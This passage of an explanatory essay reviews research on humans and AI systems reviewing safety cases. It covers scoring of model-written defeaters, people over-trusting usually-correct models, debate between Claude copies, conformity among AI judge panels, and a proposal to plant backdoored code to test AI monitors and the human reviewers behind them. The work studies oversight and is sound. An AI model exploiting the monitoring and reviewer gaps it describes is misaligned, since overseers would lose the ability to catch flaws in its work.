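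Experts don't score these doubts very consistently either. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) checked how often two safety experts agreed when scoring whether each of the 171 defeaters gave a specific flaw, a location and a reason. On the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, they gave the same score to 42 out of 75, or 56 per cent, while chance alone would have produced 57 per cent. Their best agreement on any part of either case was a kappa of 0.44.

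Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the scores. Its average F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84. But they trained it on defeaters the experts agreed on, which were probably the easier ones. The scores it predicts also mostly reflect whether a doubt is specific and reasonable, so a doubt can score well and still be mistaken.

### What people do with AI help

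A list of doubts helps only if the human reviewer uses it well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes older experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models also invented problems. More recent experiments have been less encouraging.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies of people checking an AI system that was usually right. In one, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine or the invented language Lojban. For each question, they guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 for a few minutes and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered three of the four correctly. Participants scored 55 per cent before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards, below the 75 per cent they would have scored by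 always accepting its answer.

The published figures also imply a rough hit rate and false-alarm rate.

| | AI's answer was wrong (192 cases) | AI's answer was right (576 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant rejected it | 72 (38%) | about 103 (18%) |

That gives a d′ of about 0.6, so participants had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, but not much. The 72 successes overstate this ability, because in 20 of them the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. Participants succeeded by catching the model in a contradiction or piecing together what it told them in only 40 of the 72.

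Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, because they were less inclined to accept its answers. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, but the result is plausible and resembles the earlier finding that people judge evidence more fairly when they have to consider the opposite.

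The other study is closer to giving a reviewer a list of defeaters. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning for each question, and knew that its answers were usually but not always right. About half, chosen at random, also got a ranked list of questions to check, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer. Where GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one question on the list was likely to point a non-expert towards the truth.

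The list didn't help. People who had it scored 73 per cent, those without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 75 per cent. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. That difference disappeared in the next 39, who had better instructions and a bonus for each correct answer. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong.

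These participants were not experts. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But when the people were better at the task than the AI, the combination usually beat both. An AI critique may therefore be most useful to an auditor who knows more than the model about how tests go wrong.

Critiques may also make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to show much, but if the critique made their ratings more similar, they could all have overlooked any flaws it left out. An organisation that measured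 only agreement would still count the closer ratings as an improvement.

### Two AI systems arguing

Debate is meant to keep the judge from relying on one AI system's opinion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, other people questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one.

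| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups voting after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 were right after, and 53 out of 92 isn't reliably better than tossing a coin. The debate group also started ten points below the group with one advocate, so it had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance too.

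The voting result is more promising for a panel of reviewers. Talking in groups after reading a debate did not make people more accurate (63.0 per cent were right before talking and 62.2 per cent after), so it may be enough for reviewers to judge separately and then vote. Confident judgments were also more likely to be right here, unlike in the work by Recchia and colleagues. When people were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate, 74 per cent of their judgments were right, compared with 61 per cent of all judgments.

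Neither research team tested whether the layout of the material makes AI help more useful. The debates were in prose, and everyone who received the research questions got them as a list. Zhou and colleagues varied the layout of AI-written maths solutions, and students found more faulty steps in the structured versions, but those students had no AI critic. Ought's claim trees came with human-written objections, and every judge who saw evidence also saw objections. A next experiment could be to give reviewers the same AI critique with either a tree or prose, since a critique that refers to a label such as "S2" may be quicker to check against a tree.

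### Shared blind spots

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can cover an entire safety argument. A model can look for what would make a claim false at each of the 506 elements in the CERN diagram, and repeat the search after every revision. Few companies would pay people to do that, and someone who checks several hundred boxes in a row will probably get careless.

But the model may have helped write the argument it is checking. If a model drafted the case for M and treated low scores as proof of inability, another copy of the same model may well accept that step. Asking more copies won't necessarily help. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges, some instructed to start with a false belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges switched to the majority view 26 per cent of the time when they were right and 18 per cent of the time when they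 were wrong. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, with outnumbered judges switching 19 per cent of the time when right and 26 per cent when wrong. The difference between the two kinds of panel was clearer with seven judges. Instructing judges to start with false beliefs makes the test artificial, but the results give a company some reason to have a different developer's model review a case that its own model helped write.

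*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) raises the possibility that people sometimes produce good cases because they struggle. If so, a model that makes the writing easy could remove the effort that exposes gaps to the writer, leaving more for the reviewer to find.

How a company combines the human and the AI reviewer also matters. Suppose that an AI reviewer catches 80 per cent of flaws and a human reading alone catches 40 per cent. If they work separately and pool their lists, and their misses are independent, only

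$$0.2 \times 0.6 = 12\%$$

of the flaws get past both. If the human misses everything that the AI misses, the figure is 20 per cent. Now suppose that the human looks only at what the AI has flagged, and upholds 70 per cent of the real flaws on that list. The pair then catches

$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 56\%$$

and 44 per cent get through. The human's time has gone on removing false alarms, and some real flaws have gone with them.

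That is a reason for human reviewers to write down their own doubts before they see the AI's, as the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did before they pooled their notes. Doing so should also make them less likely to defer to the model, since they would have their own view to compare with its output. As a related precaution, Gohar and colleagues' defeater cards record whether a person or an automated tool contributed to each doubt, so an auditor could see whether any person had challenged the argument independently.

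### Testing the human reviewers too

A company can measure how well AI monitors and human reviewers catch flaws together in practice. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed that companies plant flaws, such as code changes containing hidden backdoors, in the work of their AI agents and report what share gets past both the monitors and the reviewers. Their proposal covers agents that carry out research inside AI companies, where people see very little of the work. At Anthropic, by their account, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50.

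Other industries already run similar tests. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Apollo has planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues say that no comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors "has yet been run or publicly shared".

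They also suggest planting flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model internally, and reporting how many of these proposals staff override. This would come close to testing reviewers of safety cases. A company could take a sound argument for releasing a model, replace one step with a bad inference, and see whether anyone objects before the release meeting.

As described, both scores count only hits, so companies would also need to report how often staff reject sound work and sound proposals. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who suspect a test behave differently, so the results will probably look better than everyday performance. Planting flaws in routine work all year, as airports do, should reduce that effect. Companies should also publish how many flaws they planted, because even if reviewers caught all 50 planted flaws, the true miss rate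 could still be almost 6 per cent.
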